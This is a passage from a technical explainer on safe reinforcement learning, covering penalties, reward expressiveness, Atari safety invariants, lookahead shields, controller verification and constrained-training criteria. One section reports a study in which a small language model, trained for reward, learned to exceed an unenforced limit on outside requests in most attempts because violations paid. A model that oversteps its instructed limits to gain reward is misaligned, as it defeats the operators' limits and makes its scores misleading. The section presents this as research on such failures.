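Massiani and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that their theorem extends to disturbances if the viability kernel is replaced with the smaller set of states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbances do. If there are no such states, they suggest limiting risk instead, but penalties are poorly suited to that. In their example, an agent can stay in a safe state for a reward of 0 or leave it for a reward of 1 and then fail. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is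 0.01, so the best permitted policy leaves with probability 0.1. The agent always leaves if the penalty for failure is below 10 and never leaves if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of leaving is equally good. No penalty makes 0.1 the only optimal probability, which is one reason to use constrained MDPs, where cost and reward stay separate.

### Training with very large penalties

A designer who doesn't know the minimum penalty could choose an enormous one, since a larger penalty never does any harm in the theorem, but this causes trouble in training. Suppose a network estimates the shortcut's return at 110 and then trains on a crash with a target of $-1{,}000{,}000$. DQN adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference, which is about $10^{12}$. Confusing the values of the two routes gives a squared difference of only 100. The correction for the crash overwhelms what the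 network has learned about ordinary trips, and it can also lower the estimates for safe states nearby.

*CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalties can make agents overly conservative and increase the variance of the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. Massiani and colleagues warn that large penalties can also lead to poor exploration. An agent that crashes early in training may avoid the whole area afterwards and never discover that most of it is safe. A moderate penalty does not remove the conflict between safety and task reward. *FAITH* (2026) points out that penalty methods make the two compete within a single optimization, so a change to the weights that reduces violations can also reduce task performance.

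The theorem's proof also does not apply to neural networks. It relies on a larger penalty lowering the values outside the kernel without changing those inside, which no longer holds when both come from the same weights. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in this case.

Penalties can nevertheless work well in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which penalty methods found useful controllers that satisfied the constraints and outperformed specialized algorithms. However, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) point out in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained with the main constrained methods may perform well but, without a formal guarantee, can still fail catastrophically in use.

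### Agents that act partly at random

Some widely used algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, reward randomness as well as performance. They add a bonus to the return, equal to a number $\alpha$ times the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. The bonus encourages the agent to keep trying different actions during training. The number $\alpha$ is called the temperature, and the optimal policy is

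$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{q(s,b)/\alpha}}$$

where $q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including future bonuses. An exponential is never zero, so every action has some probability, even accelerating towards the wall.

For this reason, no finite penalty makes such an agent exactly safe, as Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show in *Viability of Future Actions*. They prove a weaker property called $\delta$-safety: for any $\delta$ above zero, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each action that leaves the viability kernel at or below $\delta$. With two actions, the worse one has a probability of one in a million when its value is lower by about $13.8\alpha$, so doubling the temperature $\alpha$ doubles the gap that the penalty has to create. If the agent faces such a choice at every step, even this small probability adds up.

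Developers often switch the randomness off after training, so the agent always takes its most probable action. The 2025 paper proves that the resulting policy is safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. This result again assumes deterministic dynamics, finitely many states and an exactly optimal policy.

Some randomness in training can even help. In a grid world with a cliff, agents trained at a higher temperature walked further from the edge, where they had more safe actions to choose from. Massiani and colleagues also trained agents to balance a simulated pendulum and to control a one-legged hopping robot. They then switched off the agents' own randomness, added random noise to the actions and ran 100 episodes for each temperature. Agents trained at higher temperatures coped with more noise, though some of the hoppers had learned to stand still. However, with a fixed penalty, a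 high enough temperature makes the random policy itself less safe. An opponent who chose the worst disturbance at each step would also be a harder test than random noise.

### What a single reward cannot express

So far the reward has been *scalar* (a single number) and *Markovian* (dependent only on the current state and action). *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no such reward can express certain objectives, including some that are natural for safety.

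One of these objectives applies when a designer has several reward functions and wants to rank policies by the lowest of their expected returns. For a vehicle, one reward might measure the protection of passengers and the other that of pedestrians. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that can repeatedly choose between an action that earns one unit of the first reward and an action that earns one unit of the second. With a discount factor of 0.9 and only one state, three possible policies have these returns:

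| Policy | First return | Second return | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always the first action | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B: always the second action | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| M: toss a coin at every step | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The designer ranks M first, with A and B tied below it. Suppose a single reward gave the same ranking, with $u$ points for the first action and $v$ for the second. The expected returns would then be $10u$ for A, $10v$ for B and $5u + 5v$ for M. Since A and B tie, $u = v$, so M's expected return is also $10u$. All three policies tie, which contradicts the ranking, so no such reward exists.

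Skalse and Abate show that this problem is general. A single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of them gives the same ranking. The lowest return is not a weighted sum, except in the trivial case where the same reward always gives the lowest return. Maximising the lowest return is still weaker than a worst-case guarantee, because each return is an average over runs.

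A second result is that maximising expected return cannot capture some forms of risk aversion. Many people would prefer 5 points for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe such preferences with a curve that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root. With the square root, the certain option scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, a designer cannot change the rewards so that the return of every run becomes the square root of what it was. If two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their returns can differ only in scale and by a constant, and neither difference changes which gamble is better.

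Under a square root, each further point is worth less than the one before, so the reward for a step would have to depend on how much the agent has already collected. A designer can solve this by storing the running total in the state, just as the state can include brake temperature, but the agent then has many more states to learn about. Adding memory to the state does not help with the lowest-return objective. A policy that tosses one coin at the start and then follows A or B for good also has returns of 5 and 5, but under any single reward its expected return is the average of A's and B's.

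Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". For one known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and write a reward accordingly, but no single reward works in every environment. An instruction to stay out of dangerous states has the same problem, because the dynamics determine which states are dangerous. For example, a reward based on which states are dangerous on dry asphalt will be wrong about some states on ice.

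### The best policy and the full ranking

These results are compatible with the penalty theorem, which says that a scalar reward can express the objective of earning the most reward without ever failing, because the two papers define expressing an objective differently. *Safe Value Functions* requires only that the best policies under the reward be the right ones, while Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate agree that a reward can express a great deal under the weaker definition. For example, if a policy always takes the same action in a given state, a designer can make it the best policy by giving a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and $-1$ for all others.

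The shortcut example shows the difference if the vehicle can also stay parked, for a return of 0. Someone who puts safety first would compare policies by their crash risk and use return only to break ties, ranking the safe route first, then parking, then the shortcut. With $p = 0.00001$ and $C = 2{,}000{,}000$, the expected returns are 100 for the safe route, about 90 for the shortcut and 0 for parking. Ranking by expected return also puts the safe route first, but it puts the shortcut above parking.

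Raising $C$ above about 11 million corrects the order of these three. But a policy that takes the shortcut on one trip in a million and the safe route otherwise still has an expected return close to 100, even though its risk should place it below parking. However large the penalty, a policy that takes the shortcut rarely enough will rank above parking. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, no other scalar Markovian reward can produce a safety-first ranking either.

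Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the stricter definition also covers how the other policies rank. If the safe route is long and the agent never completes it during training, the agent is left to choose between the shortcut and parking. It then takes the shortcut, even with a penalty of 2,000,000.

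## Do agents trained for reward keep simple safety invariants?

The shortcut and the penalty theorem are about optimal policies. To test trained agents, Giacobbe and Kroening, with Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig and Hjalmar Wijk, wrote down invariants for Atari games in 2021 and checked the agents' runs against them. The agents of that time broke most of the invariants, including some that were easy to keep.

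### How the Atari study worked

To get the best agents available, the researchers ranked 29 algorithms by the number of games in which each placed among the top five. They kept the four leading algorithms for which trained agents already existed (A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow) and added the older DQN for comparison. Using existing agents meant that mistakes in the researchers' own training could not distort the results. The five algorithms gave seven agents because some agents differed only in who had programmed the algorithm.

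Their 43 properties cover about 30 games (the paper gives 30 in one place and 31 in another). The researchers had hoped to define unsafe states from the console's memory, but its contents were too hard to interpret, so their code used the lives, the score and the screen instead. In Boxing, an opponent who lands 100 hits wins by a knockout, so the code adds up the points lost and marks the state unsafe when the total reaches $-100$. In Assault, a shooting game, firing too often overheats the gun and costs a life. Being shot changes the life counter in the same way, so the code reads the heat bar on the screen. Labels based on pixels took the most work and were the most likely to contain mistakes.

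Some properties are much harder to satisfy than others, so the researchers identified two groups they considered easy. A property is *shallow* if the agent could always have avoided a violation by acting differently within the last 10 frames, about a sixth of a second. Avoiding overheating is shallow because the player only has to stop firing just before the bar fills up. A property is *minimal* if an agent has to satisfy it to score even 10% of what a human scores. Hitting at least one pin in Bowling is minimal but not shallow, because the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames earlier.

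To check an agent, the researchers varied only how many frames it had to wait before its first move. They used 30 waiting times, which gave 30 starting states. After the wait, both the game and the agent were deterministic, so each start led to exactly one trace. They ran all 30 traces to the end and inspected every state. An agent satisfied a property only if no trace contained an unsafe state. The check was exhaustive for this small set of starts, so a pass was a worst-case guarantee over them.

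### What the agents did

Across the 301 pairings of seven agents with 43 properties, the agent satisfied the property in 72 (24%). All seven agents violated the same 24 properties, and only 4 properties were satisfied by all seven. Giacobbe and Kroening's shorter conference version of the paper reports 42 properties and six agents, but the same totals of 24 and 4.

How hard a property is for humans to satisfy poorly predicted whether agents satisfied it. Some agents never lost a life in certain games, which is hard for people, yet every agent let the gun overheat in Assault. Three of the four properties that all agents satisfied were minimal, such as not missing every pin in bowling. An agent that misses every pin scores nothing, so training for reward also removes that failure.

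Agents that earned more reward were generally safer. Reward correlated with the share of safe traces at $r = 0.69$, so it accounts for about half of the variation in safety ($r^2 \approx 0.48$). No algorithm reached a safety score of 50%. IQN produced the most safe traces, followed by A3C and Ape-X. Even two implementations of DQN by different programmers differed noticeably.

In most pairs, either all 30 traces were safe or none were, and the DQN agent in the later shield experiment violated at least 26 of the 43 properties from every start. The researchers' conclusion that "most agents satisfy most of the safety properties most of the time", with relatively rare violations remaining, is therefore misleading about whole runs. It may be true frame by frame, since an agent that loses one life in a five-minute game spends almost the whole game in safe states. Anyone checking the properties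 would have seen most of these failures in the first game, whereas the rare crash on the shortcut could stay hidden for 10,000 trips.

The researchers suggest that an agent may violate a safety property because the reward does not cover it or because the agent has not trained enough. They often found traces in which an agent handled a dangerous situation well and then failed in a simple one.

### Looking a few steps ahead

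If an agent could avoid a violation by changing its last few actions, a program that looks a few steps ahead should be able to prevent it. The researchers built such a program and called it a *bounded-prescience shield*. It relies on the emulator, the software that imitates the console. As Giacobbe and Kroening explain on a poster about the work, the emulator can return to an earlier state, so the shield can try out actions and then undo them. At each step it works as follows:

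1. It lets the agent play on in the emulator for $H$ steps. If no unsafe state comes up, the agent's action goes ahead.
2. If one does, the shield rolls the game back and tries other sequences of actions.
3. It forbids every action that does not begin at least one safe sequence of $H$ steps.
4. From the remaining actions, it takes the one that the agent's network scores highest.
5. If it has forbidden all the actions, it takes the agent's original choice.

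In Freeway, for example, a bird has to cross a busy road. The shield blocks "up" when a car is about to pass in front of the bird and lets the agent choose freely when the road is clear.

One safe sequence is enough because the game is deterministic and the agent chooses all the later actions. If the cars could behave in several ways, the agent would need a safe response to each way.

With the shield at $H = 5$, both DQN and IQN satisfied all the shallow properties from all 30 starts, without further training. Looking three steps ahead was enough to prevent the violations that the researchers had judged simple. The shield also fixed violations of some harder properties that the agents had satisfied in most traces but not all. But 26 other properties for DQN and 21 for IQN had no safe traces with or without the shield.

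The computation needed grows quickly as the shield looks further ahead. With $n$ actions available at each step, there are up to $n^H$ sequences to try over $H$ steps. Atari games have 18 actions, which gives about 1.9 million sequences for $H = 5$ and 3.6 trillion for $H = 10$. To prevent a missed throw in Bowling, the shield would have to look hundreds of frames ahead. It usually tries far fewer sequences than these figures, because it starts with the agent's own plan, which is mostly safe. It also stores unsafe sequences from one step to the next.

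The vehicle and the wall show what happens when $H$ is too small. At 20 metres per second, with steps of a tenth of a second, the vehicle covers less than 10 metres in five steps even under full braking. A shield with $H = 5$ would not interfere until the wall was less than 10 metres away. The vehicle needs 40 metres and four seconds to stop, so it would still hit the wall at about 17 metres per second. To prevent this, the shield would have to look 40 steps ahead. With only three actions (accelerate, coast and brake), it would have to check up to $3^{40}$ sequences, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$. A designer who knows that full braking is always the safest action has to check only one of them, but for most Atari games nobody has such a rule.

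### Why the shield barely raised the score

The shielded agents earned only slightly more reward on average. The researchers suggest this may be why training doesn't remove the violations. If an agent gains almost no reward by keeping its gun cool, the training signal for learning to do so is weak.

This is consistent with the correlation of 0.69 between reward and safety across agents and games. Agents that play well tend both to score highly and to stay alive, so the two rise together. The shield removes some of one agent's violations without improving the rest of its play.

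The explanation is most convincing for the shallow properties, because the shield prevented those violations and scores hardly changed. It may not apply to the properties that the shield could not repair, since agents able to avoid those violations might have scored much higher.

### Limits of the Atari study

The 24% figure depends on which properties the researchers chose, and it would have been higher if they had left out demanding ones such as the strike in Bowling. The failures on shallow properties are harder to dismiss, because most people would think it reasonable to expect an agent not to overheat its own gun.

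A single violation, if correctly labelled, shows that an agent can break an invariant, but a pass from 30 starts shows only that the agent kept it in those 30 traces. Each frame skip can have one of three lengths, so 100 actions can play out in $3^{100}$ ways, about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Nobody could run all of these, and an agent that passed from 30 starts might fail in some of them. Developers can, however, choose starts that are more likely to reveal a failure. In its vehicle example, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* plans 500 trials from random positions and another 250 that begin only 20 to 30 centimetres from an obstacle.

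The agents also had no safety training. Their reward was the game's score, whereas the developer of a driving agent would normally include a penalty for collisions. The study therefore shows that high reward does not ensure safety, but it does not show how safe agents are when developers try to make them safe. The shield also could not be used on a vehicle as it is, because its forecasts came from the same emulator that ran the game. A vehicle would need a simulator that correctly predicts what happens on the road.

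### A later check of driving and docking controllers

Checks of whole runs are still less common than checks of single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the single-decision methods as the most mature. For example, such a method can prove that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses "forward", even if its sensor readings are slightly off. But small errors can add up over a long run, so a policy may pass the check at every step and still end in a collision.

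Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, checked whole runs from every starting state in a region. They used a type of network that divides the state space into small cells and takes one fixed action in each. Their program starts with a box of states and calculates a new box guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach by the next step. It splits this box along the cell borders and repeats the calculation. If no box ever touches the unsafe set, the controller is safe from every starting state in the region. If one does, either the controller is unsafe or the box was larger than necessary. The program then tries to make the proof succeed by changing the actions in a few cells.

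One of their tasks was docking a spacecraft. They trained three controllers in the same way, apart from the random numbers used in training, and also ran each one in simulation:

| Controller | Average reward before repair | Safe runs from the region covered by the proof | Safe runs from a circle 130 metres out | Cells changed for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.066 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| 2 | 2.994 | 100% | 95.6% | 0 |
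| 3 | 3.003 | 75.9% | 96.0% | 3,309 |

The second and third controllers earned similar rewards, but nearly a quarter of the third controller's runs from the region were unsafe. The second controller passed the proof without any changes. Its failures in 4.4% of runs from the circle don't contradict the proof, which covers only starts inside the region.

In another task, cruise control, a car must avoid hitting a car in front that drives at constant speed. This is the same problem as the vehicle and the wall when expressed in distance and relative speed. All five trained controllers needed repairs before they passed. The test was severe because its starting states reached almost to the edge of the dangerous ones, where ordinary driving rarely begins. After the repairs, the program could prove that the cars would never collide, however long they drove. The average reward also rose from 2,434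 to 3,861. Training had left these controllers unsafe even though safer behavior would have brought much more reward, which was not the case for the Atari agents.

More training did not reliably fix the problem either. Kresse and colleagues gave conventional networks another 200,000 steps of training aimed at the safety condition. None of these networks was safe in all its test runs, and some lost much of their reward.

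In a third task, a car had to steer past two obstacles. The trained controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the program found a possible violation at the third step. Changing 39 cells was enough for the proof. Simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells, so the 1,000 runs may have missed a real failure. Alternatively, the boxes may have been too large and there was no failure.

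### When breaking the rule pays

In the Atari games, agents mostly gained little by keeping the shallow properties. Reward conflicts more strongly with a rule when an agent earns more by breaking it. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) introduces such tasks for a small language model with 4 billion weights. In one task, the model completes computing jobs and can send some of the work to an outside service. The instructions limit the total number of requests it may send. The software doesn't enforce this limit, but it records every request, so a program can check whether the model exceeded it. The model can always complete the task within the limit, but it earns more reward by going over.

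Shen compared the original model with two trained versions. One had trained for reward alone, and the other lost one point of reward in any run that broke a rule. Each made 48 attempts:

| Model | Attempts over the allowance | Attempts where this beat the best permitted score | Work completed (1 is the maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1% | 12.5% | 0.675 |
| Trained for reward | 75.0% | 70.8% | 0.908 |
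| Trained with a penalty | 8.3% | 0% | 0.689 |

The comparison starts with the same model, so it shows the effect of training more directly than the Atari study does. Training for reward nearly tripled the violations, but the model also completed more work, so its developer would have seen only an improvement in the score. The penalty removed all the violations that scored above the best permitted score. Four attempts still went over the allowance without beating that score, which suggests mistakes rather than a strategy. When the instructions allowed more requests, the model trained with the penalty used them and completed 0.965 of the work, so it had not simply learned to avoid the outside service.

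In another experiment, the model learned to commit profitable violations even though only a quarter of the training tasks offered one. After 128 rounds of training, it committed a profitable violation in 97.9% of its attempts at restricted versions of the computing task.

These percentages come from one small model, and Shen designed the tasks so that breaking the rule would earn reward. They show how strongly training can reinforce a rewarded violation, but not how often ordinary training tasks reward one. Shen expects real training data to include conflicts between rules and reward, and suspects that developers cannot avoid them entirely at a large scale.

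## What do different safety criteria promise?

Researchers have defined "safe" mathematically in several ways, and some of these definitions allow the shortcut with the rare crash. With $p = 0.001$ and $C = 1{,}000$, the shortcut returns −1,000 once in 1,000 times and 110 otherwise. Its average return is 108.89, while the safe route always returns 100. The criteria below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

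### A budget for expected cost

A *constrained MDP* is an MDP with a second signal, a cost $c$ that is never negative, and a budget $d$ for its expected total:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

If the cost function assigns 1 to a crash and 0 to everything else, the shortcut's expected cost is 0.001 per trip. The shortcut meets a budget of 0.01, and would still meet it if the road were ten times as dangerous. The budget limits only the average over runs, so it doesn't rule out any particular trace.

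Discounting makes late failures count less toward the cost budget. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at step 500 counts as less than 0.007. A budget of 0.01 therefore allows a policy that crashes in every run after driving for 500 steps (50 seconds).

### A limit on the probability of failure

A *chance constraint* limits how likely the agent is to enter the failure set within a horizon of $H$ steps:

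$$P(s_t \in F \ \text{for some}\ t \le H) \le \delta$$

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of entering an "error state". Under this definition, a single trace may still fail, but crashing later does not lower a policy's risk.

Whether the shortcut passes depends on the horizon. With a limit of 0.01, it passes for horizons of up to ten trips but not for eleven. Over 1,000 trips, the probability of a crash is 63%.

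A budget on unsafe steps can be at least as strict as a chance constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the expected number of unsafe steps, without discounting, is never lower than the probability of at least one. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps therefore also limits the probability of any unsafe step to 0.01. If the unsafe step is a crash that ends the run, the two constraints are equivalent.

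### The mean of the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes. For a return $R$ it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon} q(u)\, du$$

where $q(u)$ is the $u$-quantile, so $q(0.05)$ is the return that separates the worst 5% of runs from the rest. The worst 1% of trips on the shortcut consists of all the crashes (0.1% of trips) and another 0.9% that return 110. The mean is $0.1 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.9 \times 110 = -1$, far below the safe route's 100. The mean of the worst 10% is 98.9, which still favours the safe route, but the mean of the worst 20% is 104.45, which favours the shortcut. The verdict changes at about 11%, and nothing in the mathematics tells the designer which level to choose. At any level above zero, a permitted policy may still crash on a single trip.

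A designer can also put a CVaR limit on the cost, which caps the mean cost of the worst fraction of runs, as Yang (2023) does in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. This adds little when the cost can only be 0 or 1. For example, limiting the mean cost of the worst 10% of trips to 0.01 is equivalent to limiting the probability of a crash to 0.001. A CVaR limit is more useful when some runs are much worse than others. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) note in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that if the expected cost is at most $d$, the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs can still average $d/\varepsilon$. With a limit of 25 on the expected cost, the worst tenth of runs could average 250.

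The tail is also hard to estimate. In Keswani and colleagues' bound, the error in the CVaR grows with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so at the 1% level it is ten times the typical quantile error. Yang warns that fitting a bell curve, a common shortcut, may underestimate the safety cost. A bell curve with the same mean and spread as the delivery vehicle's returns puts the average of the worst 0.1% at about −9, while the true average is −1,000.

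### The worst of several models

The criteria so far assume that the designer knows the probabilities. A *robust MDP* replaces the transition model $P$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate models and asks for the best expected return under the least favourable one:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Suppose engineers know only that the crash probability lies between 0.0005 and 0.002. At 0.002 the shortcut still averages 107.78, so the robust choice is to take it. That choice changes only if the set includes crash probabilities above about 1 in 111. The value within each model is still an average, so a single trace can end in a crash.

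This is closely related to CVaR. If the crash were ten times as likely, at 1 in 100, the shortcut's plain average would be 98.9, which equals the mean of the worst 10% of outcomes at the original probability. Optimising for the worst tenth of outcomes in effect means planning for a world where bad outcomes are up to ten times as common.

### Probability zero and every disturbance

A stricter requirement is that failure has probability zero:

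$$P(s_t \in F \ \text{for some}\ t \ge 0) = 0$$

Mathematicians say that such a policy is safe *almost surely*. The shortcut violates this requirement at $p = 0.001$ and would still violate it at one in a trillion. Since costs are never negative, a constrained MDP with a budget of exactly zero imposes the same requirement, if every failed state has a positive cost. (Wachi and colleagues also cover a looser version, in which every run, with probability 1, stays within a positive budget. A vehicle might be allowed three seconds above the speed limit on each trip, but never four.)

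The strongest criterion is the worst-case guarantee. It uses no probabilities and requires $s_t \notin F$ at every step, for every start state in $S_0$ and every environment behaviour in the class $E$.

These last two criteria can differ because an event with probability zero may still be possible. Suppose the vehicle's camera misses the wall only when the sun stands at exactly 30 degrees. If the angle varies continuously, any exact value has probability zero, so the vehicle is safe almost surely. But it crashes when the angle is 30 degrees, so it is not safe under every disturbance.

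The two criteria coincide when $E$ contains exactly the behaviours that the probability model treats as possible and each step has only finitely many possible outcomes. Any violation then occurs after a finite sequence of outcomes, and every such sequence has a probability above zero. The criteria usually coincide for continuous disturbances too, if small changes in the disturbance lead to small changes in the trace. If one gust pushes the vehicle a centimetre into the wall, slightly weaker gusts also push it into the wall, and together these gusts have a positive probability. The criteria differ in the camera example because the vehicle's behaviour jumps at a single angle.

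In practice, almost-sure and worst-case safety differ more when the probability model leaves out a possible failure. If the model gives brake failure a probability of zero, a policy can be almost surely safe without being able to handle it. If an engineer includes brake failure in $E$, however, a worst-case guarantee must cover it.

### Heger's criterion and the objection to it

The worst-case criterion in reinforcement learning goes back to Heger (1994), who argued in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* that an expected value can be a treacherous basis for decisions. He proposed to judge a policy by its worst possible return:

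$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\tau}\ \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $\tau$ ranges over the traces that $\pi$ can produce. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), which has the worst case as one of its main categories, reproduces Heger's example of two policies. The first has an average return one point higher than the second, but its worst return is 266 points lower, so Heger's criterion selects the second. The criterion also rejects the shortcut, whose worst return is −1,000, compared with 100 for the alternative.

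To learn such policies, Heger changed one line of Q-learning:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left(\hat{Q}(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right)$$

The entries start high and can only fall. After the first crash, the entry for the shortcut drops to −1,000, and later good trips cannot raise it. Before the first crash, the entry is 110, so the method cannot detect a danger the agent has not yet encountered.

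Many researchers found Heger's criterion too cautious. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Mihatsch and Neuneier called it "typically too restrictive", and García and Fernández agreed that it gives weight to severe events so rare that they may never occur. They cite a 2003 test by Gaskett in a simulated world with a cliff and random movements, where the pessimism of Heger's method could do more harm than good. A compromise that weighted the best and worst next actions equally sometimes reached the goal, which Heger's method did not. In 1994, Heger had proposed a softer version that ignores returns below a chosen probability. At a level of 1%, that version ignores the crash on the shortcut.

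The delivery vehicle example supports the objection. The safe route presumably carries some risk of a crash too. If that risk is one in ten million, the worst return is −1,000 on both routes, so Heger's criterion ranks them equally and ranks staying parked, with a return of 0, above both. Anyone who needs the deliveries made would want a criterion that distinguishes one crash in a thousand from one in ten million. An expected-cost budget, a chance constraint or CVaR can do this with a suitable threshold or level, but the requirement of probability zero rules out both routes.

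Training can run into the same problem. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained simulated cars to turn across traffic and merge onto a highway. When they raised the collision penalty from 50 to values such as 1,000, the cars often did not attempt the manoeuvre. They instead trained the cars for CVaR, with the CVaR level as an adjustable input. At low levels, the cars waited for wider gaps, took longer and collided less.

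An expected budget is the right tool for costs that matter only in total, such as tyre wear. The case for weaker criteria is less convincing for irreversible losses, because worst-case guarantees are unworkable mostly when the class of disturbances $E$ is too wide. A designer can leave one-in-ten-million events out of $E$ and account for them with a failure rate instead. García and Fernández also point out that someone has to choose the threshold for a positive budget, and it may well be too permissive or too restrictive.

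### How constrained training works

Most methods for training deep agents under constraints use an expected-cost budget. *Lagrangian* methods turn it into a penalty, as in the earlier discussion of rewards, but let the size of the penalty change during training. They maximise

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

over policies, while adjusting the penalty $\lambda$ by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

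where $\eta$ is a small step size. The penalty rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the designer takes the crash penalty out of the reward and allows 0.0005 crashes per trip. The best permitted policy takes the shortcut on a random half of its trips. But while $\lambda$ is below 9,890, the agent does best by always taking the shortcut, so it crashes at twice the permitted rate and $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 9,890, the agent does best by never taking the shortcut, and $\lambda$ falls again. Over a cycle, the agent spends about half its time on each route, so its average crash rate over training meets the permitted rate. At any moment, though, the agent is either exceeding that rate or giving up all of the extra reward.

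Real agents change more gradually, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the same swing in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. The penalty lags behind the policy and then overshoots, so training alternates between violations and excessive caution. Sampling makes this worse because a batch of 100 trips on the shortcut contains no crash about 90% of the time, and $\lambda$ then falls even though the agent is over budget.

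*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, works without an adjustable penalty. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d \ \text{ and }\ \bar{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \rho$$

The second condition keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to those of the old one, so that CPO can use data from the old policy to predict how the new one will perform. If no nearby policy meets the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward. An untrained agent usually starts above the limit, so it violates the constraint while it recovers. It can also violate the constraint later, because CPO's predictions rely on samples and approximations.

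Even perfect training would not prevent violations on individual runs. The policy that takes the shortcut half the time meets its budget exactly but still crashes once in 2,000 trips.

### Measured violation rates

In Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, the budget is usually well above zero, for example 25 per run. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a budget above zero makes no sense for catastrophic failures, so they set it to zero. They also identify a problem with CPO at that setting. If the only way to earn reward leads through a yard where one action is dangerous and another is safe, the quickest way to reduce cost is to stop entering the yard, so CPO may never learn the safe action.

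Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the greatest cost reduction available nearby (75% in their main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. For finite MDPs and exact updates, they prove that if some policy achieves zero cost, SB-TRPO converges to zero cost and the highest reward compatible with it. The experiments use neural networks and sampled data instead of exact updates. The researchers trained each method for 20 million steps from five random initialisations. The table shows the share of runs with at least one violation in the last 50 runs of training.

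| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 1% | 1% | 19% | 14% |
| Point Push | 21% | 23% | 22% | 41% |
| Car Push | 29% | 7% | 11% | 35% |
| Point Goal | 32% | 14% | 21% | 53% |
| Car Goal | 34% | 18% | 25% | 55% |
| Hopper Velocity | 0% | 0% | 40% | 42% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 2% | 1% | 67% | 43% |

TRPO and PPO are two standard training algorithms, used here with a Lagrangian penalty. In the push and goal tasks, a robot has to move an object or itself to a target while avoiding hazards. Every method in the table broke the constraint in at least 7% of runs on these tasks. CPO looks safest overall, but its average reward was negative on five of the seven tasks when runs with a violation counted as zero. SB-TRPO earned positive reward on all seven but broke the constraint more often on most of the harder ones.

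These rates may overstate how unsafe the finished agents would be, because agents still act partly at random during training. The rates are also averages, and results varied widely between initialisations. For PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper Velocity, the standard deviation was 44 percentage points, which suggests that some of the five agents were nearly always safe and others hardly ever. Still, rates of 7% to 55% are far from an invariant, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards that operate while the agent is in use.

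They also tried the older methods with a budget of 15. On the easier tasks, the agents used up this budget and became much less safe without gaining much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly declined.

Some methods exceed the cost budget even on average. In experiments by Keswani and colleagues with a budget of 25, one Lagrangian method averaged a cost of about 40 on a task with a simulated four-legged robot and about 45 on another with a running robot. Their own method, which adjusts the penalty according to the CVaR of recent runs, averaged 3.6 and 0.0 on the same tasks.

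### Constraints on every state

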